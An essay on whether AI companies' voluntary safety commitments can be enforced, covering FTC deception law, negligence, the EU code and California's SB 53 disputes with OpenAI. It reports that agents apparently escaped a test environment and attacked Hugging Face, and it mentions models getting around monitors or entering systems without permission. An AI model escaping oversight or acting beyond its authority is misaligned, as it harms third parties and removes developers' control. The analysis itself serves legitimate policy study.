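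Like the nuclear companies, AI companies have a common interest in safety, because a serious accident at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them. But they could also try to avoid those rules through better publicity. Unlike the nuclear companies, they might gain from a rival's accident if it drove customers to them.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. INPO has 27 members and the Accord has six signatories, and firms in such small groups can watch one another more easily than firms in an industry with 1,500 companies. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear companies, which made inspecting one another easier. It is hard to imagine OpenAI's engineers spending two weeks examining Anthropic's training systems. Independent evaluators such as METR are a better option, but they need a way to put pressure on a company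 that ignores them, as INPO could by raising a plant's insurance costs or going to the regulator. In the earlier two-firm game, such pressure would be the penalty that makes it worthwhile to keep a promise.

### Why the comparison breaks down

Researchers can count emissions every year, but they can't learn much from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. King and Lenox faced a smaller version of this problem and decided not to judge firms by their accidents, which were too rare to reveal much about any one firm.

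Researchers could study chemical accidents because there were so many plants. Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. They would have about ten accidents a year, and if a programme halved that number, the drop would become clear within a few years. Now suppose six AI companies each have the same 1% chance. They would have a 55% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, or 74% if a pledge halved the risk. (These figures are invented and assume that accidents are independent.) A decade without accidents would be likely either way, so we would learn little from one about whether the pledge worked.

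The nuclear industry also has too few meltdowns to study, so it tracks smaller failures that could lead to one, such as emergency shutdowns and faults in safety equipment. AI companies could count the times a model enters a system without permission, gets around a monitor or gives dangerous help that its safeguards should have blocked. These counts would be an imperfect measure of risk, because nobody knows how closely such failures are related to a catastrophe.

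They would also have to be compulsory and cover companies that haven't signed a pledge. Firms that choose what to disclose tend to pick figures that make them look good, as Vidovic and Khanna note of voluntary greenhouse gas reports. The Toxics Release Inventory was useful for judging voluntary programmes because reporting to it was compulsory.

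## Can a voluntary commitment be enforced?

Regulators and courts can enforce some voluntary commitments, but usually indirectly. A pledge to the White House isn't a contract, because the company gets nothing in exchange and neither side expects a court to enforce it. But a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers or carelessly harmed somebody. California has also made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. Nobody appears to have won such a case against an AI company yet, although officials made the first serious attempts in late 2026.

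| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order, then fines for breaking the order |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Usually something similar | Fines, court orders and loss of profits |
| Negligence | Anyone harmed | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss | Damages |
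| Securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, and often intent or recklessness | Damages and fines |
| Contract | The customer | A promise in the contract, and a breach of it | Damages or cancellation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of a duty in the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
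| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | For example, that a large developer didn't follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy, the agency has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it was likely to affect people's decisions to buy or use a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

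If a company advertised that outside experts test every model before release, then released one that no outsider had tested, the FTC would have a good case. The claim is specific, a customer could reasonably believe it, and it might well matter to a bank choosing a supplier. If the company had promised only to "prioritise safety", it would be hard to say what a reasonable customer expected, and courts often dismiss such language as puffery.

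Promises about the future are harder to enforce than claims about the present, because a company can honestly change its mind. The FTC has a stronger case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising a practice it had stopped.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already enforced privacy policies, which companies often wrote voluntarily too. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so an AI company with no earlier order against it mostly risks years of supervision and bad publicity.

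It's also unclear whom an AI company deceives when it breaks a safety promise. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, may never have relied on anything OpenAI said about safety. Paying ChatGPT customers may have relied on those statements, although nobody broke into their computers. The FTC could argue that these customers chose the product partly because they thought its maker was careful.

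The FTC could also allege that a firm's conduct was unfair, without relying on a broken promise. It would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data.

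### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers.

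On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the agency also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

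The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case against either company since then, and a demand for documents isn't an accusation. But the agency can use its subpoena power to demand internal emails, which no outside assessor of these commitments has been able to do. Wang and colleagues could score only what firms published, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether companies followed their frameworks.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

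The most advanced case over broken safety assurances is California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

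He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company can breach an internal policy without deceiving anyone if it never told the public that it followed the policy. The state's argument therefore depends on whether OpenAI's conduct contradicted its public statements.

California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs its value to society. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it could succeed even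 if the court finds that OpenAI misled nobody.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it counted each misled user as a violation, and there were a million of them (a hypothetical number), each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

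OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Bonta, however, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

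At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Curi reports that a group of attorneys general sued on the same day as the FTC's demands, claiming that OpenAI had misled users, including children, about the chatbot's safety. Consumers are much easier to identify in those cases because the people who heard the claims also used the product.

### Negligence

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. The claimant must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, that the failure caused the harm, and that the law allows compensation for that kind of harm.

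Voluntary commitments matter mostly in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. Wildeford expects that a court can compare a developer with the rest of its industry. If nearly every frontier developer tests for dangerous biological knowledge before release, a developer that skips the test will struggle to explain why, even if it never signed a pledge.

Industry custom doesn't settle whether a firm is liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found the owner at fault, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't escape liability merely by showing that it followed common practice or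 that every other lab has the same problem.

A company's promises are also evidence. American courts often let a jury see a defendant's internal safety rules, but they don't treat every breach as negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. A promise can matter more if other people relied on it, because someone who undertakes to protect others and does it carelessly can be liable to those who counted on the protection.

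If an escaped agent damaged a company's servers, the company would argue in a negligence claim that the developer could have foreseen the danger, that rival developers isolated their tests better, and that proper monitoring would have caught the agent in time. It would seek the cost of repairs, although many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

A claim over a biological attack would be far harder to win. The claimant would have to show that the model's help made a difference and that the developer should be liable for a crime someone else committed. The damages might also exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is less of a deterrent for the worst disasters than for smaller ones.

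### Investors and customers

Safety promises to investors carry more legal risk than the same promises to the public. If a company sells shares with a prospectus that contains a materially false statement, American law can make it pay investors even if the mistake was honest. For later statements, investors usually have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless, and that they lost money when the truth came out. These rules have become more relevant since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Investors could test a company's claim that outside evaluators have access to its models, but probably not a statement like "we take safety seriously".

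Contracts are a simpler way to enforce a commitment. A hospital or government department can copy a voluntary practice into its purchase agreement, for example by requiring the supplier to report any serious incident within three days. The supplier is then legally bound to the customer, whatever the original pledge said. A company that knowingly lies about meeting such a requirement to get paid by the US government can also face triple damages under the False Claims Act, if the requirement mattered to the decision to pay. However, the contract protects only the buyer, and small buyers rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms.

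### The EU's code of practice

The EU has the clearest link between a voluntary text and a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

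The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can fulfil their obligations under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this by some other adequate means. The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other developers may get more requests for information.

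About two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Both companies are still bound by the Act, and they may have to do more work than full signatories to prove that they comply.

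The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to prove that it complied with the law.

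The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines or formal findings under these powers so far. After only four months, that is little evidence of how strict it will be.

### How American states made frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made publishing a safety framework, a practice that companies had invented, a legal duty. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

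Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The developer must publish a framework covering, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against staff who raise serious safety concerns.

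A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, because the law requires it to "comply with" the framework as well as publish it. It may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

So the state enforces a rule that the company writes. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. The maximum fine of $1 million is also low for companies of this size. One such fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

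New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028. The audits could matter more than the size of the fines, because California currently relies on the company, a whistleblower or a watchdog to learn that a developer has broken its framework.

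### The complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

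OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

The reply has two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests. It also explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the model, so nobody outside the company could have known that reading beforehand. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the original rule didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

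In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes. The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is about that framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. The framework sorts models into risk tiers, but OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

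OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

That is a reasonable answer for hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reserves its third and highest tier for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI publicly rated Astra "critical" for much the same ability, so the missing label looks like a technicality, since a reader can work out roughly where the model belongs.

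That answer is weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk for OpenAI to rely on. In the new framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 seems to require a summary of it. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework.

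OpenAI has some grounds to dispute the complaint. It promises to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It might also have done similar work under another name, since it says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. The complaint is weaker still for harmful manipulation, because the framework defines no tiers for that category.

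Nobody has announced a finding or a fine over either complaint. When Bonta sued OpenAI, he brought neither of his two claims under SB 53 itself, although a company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law. The older laws suited him better in some ways because they cover unsafe testing even when no framework does, and they allow a court to order changes and take away profits.

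### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, and companies have a practical reason to want this because they would then follow one set of rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and in the same week as the draft of a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act.

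None of this has displaced the state laws. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of the bills, and an executive order can't cancel a state statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a challenge succeeds only if a judge agrees.

According to Curi, in October the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson of the FTC co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. It isn't clear what legal power supports the mandate or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

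If Congress passes a law that sets a minimum standard, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a law that sets a maximum could remove a company's duty in one state without creating an equivalent one nationally.

### Do enforceable promises get vaguer?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could defend itself because its wording was ambiguous. If it had written that every model with a high cyber rating must have a named set of safeguards, it would have had no defence for releasing one without them. A lawyer who read about that case would advise any AI company to use qualifiers such as "may", "where appropriate" and "as needed".

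The best evidence that companies have responded in this way is that they have separated their legal frameworks from their voluntary ones. In February, critics treated the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's binding document under SB 53. Three months later, the company named the Frontier Governance Framework as its document for that law, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework still covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

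OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards while a model with critical abilities is still in development, but its legal framework is looser. In the safety section of the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define, and makes no similar promise about development. The legal framework also covers internally used models only "in some cases".

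In July, after the Hugging Face attack, critics told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have met the Preparedness Framework's "critical" standard for hacking while they were still internal. OpenAI didn't answer that point directly. If the critics are right, OpenAI may have broken its stricter document when only the looser one was enforceable under SB 53.

A voluntary document still carries legal risk when a company keeps it separate from the one the law requires. OpenAI still publishes the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator could use it as evidence of what the company told the public. But deception is harder to prove than a breach of a rule that the law specifically requires the company to follow.

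But vague wording in a 2026 document isn't necessarily caused by the law. SaferAI's low scores from 2025 show that frameworks were already vague before anybody could enforce them. The legal framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires, while OpenAI's voluntary one largely leaves them out. An honest company might well call its early attempts to measure these risks "exploratory". Companies have also continued to make strong promises outside their legal documents. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "will slow or stop" work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

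Anthropic withdrew its commitment to an unconditional pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which raises the suspicion that the law prompted the change. But the company cited competitors and ambiguous tests, and the law would have made its old policy binding only if Anthropic had chosen it as its framework, which it hadn't. A $1 million fine also seems unlikely to have made a company of that size change its central policy. The publicity and the risk of further lawsuits might be a better explanation.

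A proper test would compare each company's framework from before SB 53 with its current legal and voluntary frameworks. Researchers could use SaferAI's method, which scores definite wording higher, to see whether such wording has become rarer. They should also check whether definite promises have moved from the legal document to the voluntary one, because a company could keep all its old wording and still make less of it enforceable.

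Legislators can discourage weak commitments by deciding what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds, so the legally safest choice is a threshold the company will never cross. The EU code requires measurable levels of risk, and the Commission can reject a framework that is too vague to meet the Act's duties. A legislature could also punish a company less for missing an ambitious target and promptly reporting the failure than for hiding it. Companies would then have less to fear from putting ambitious targets in writing.
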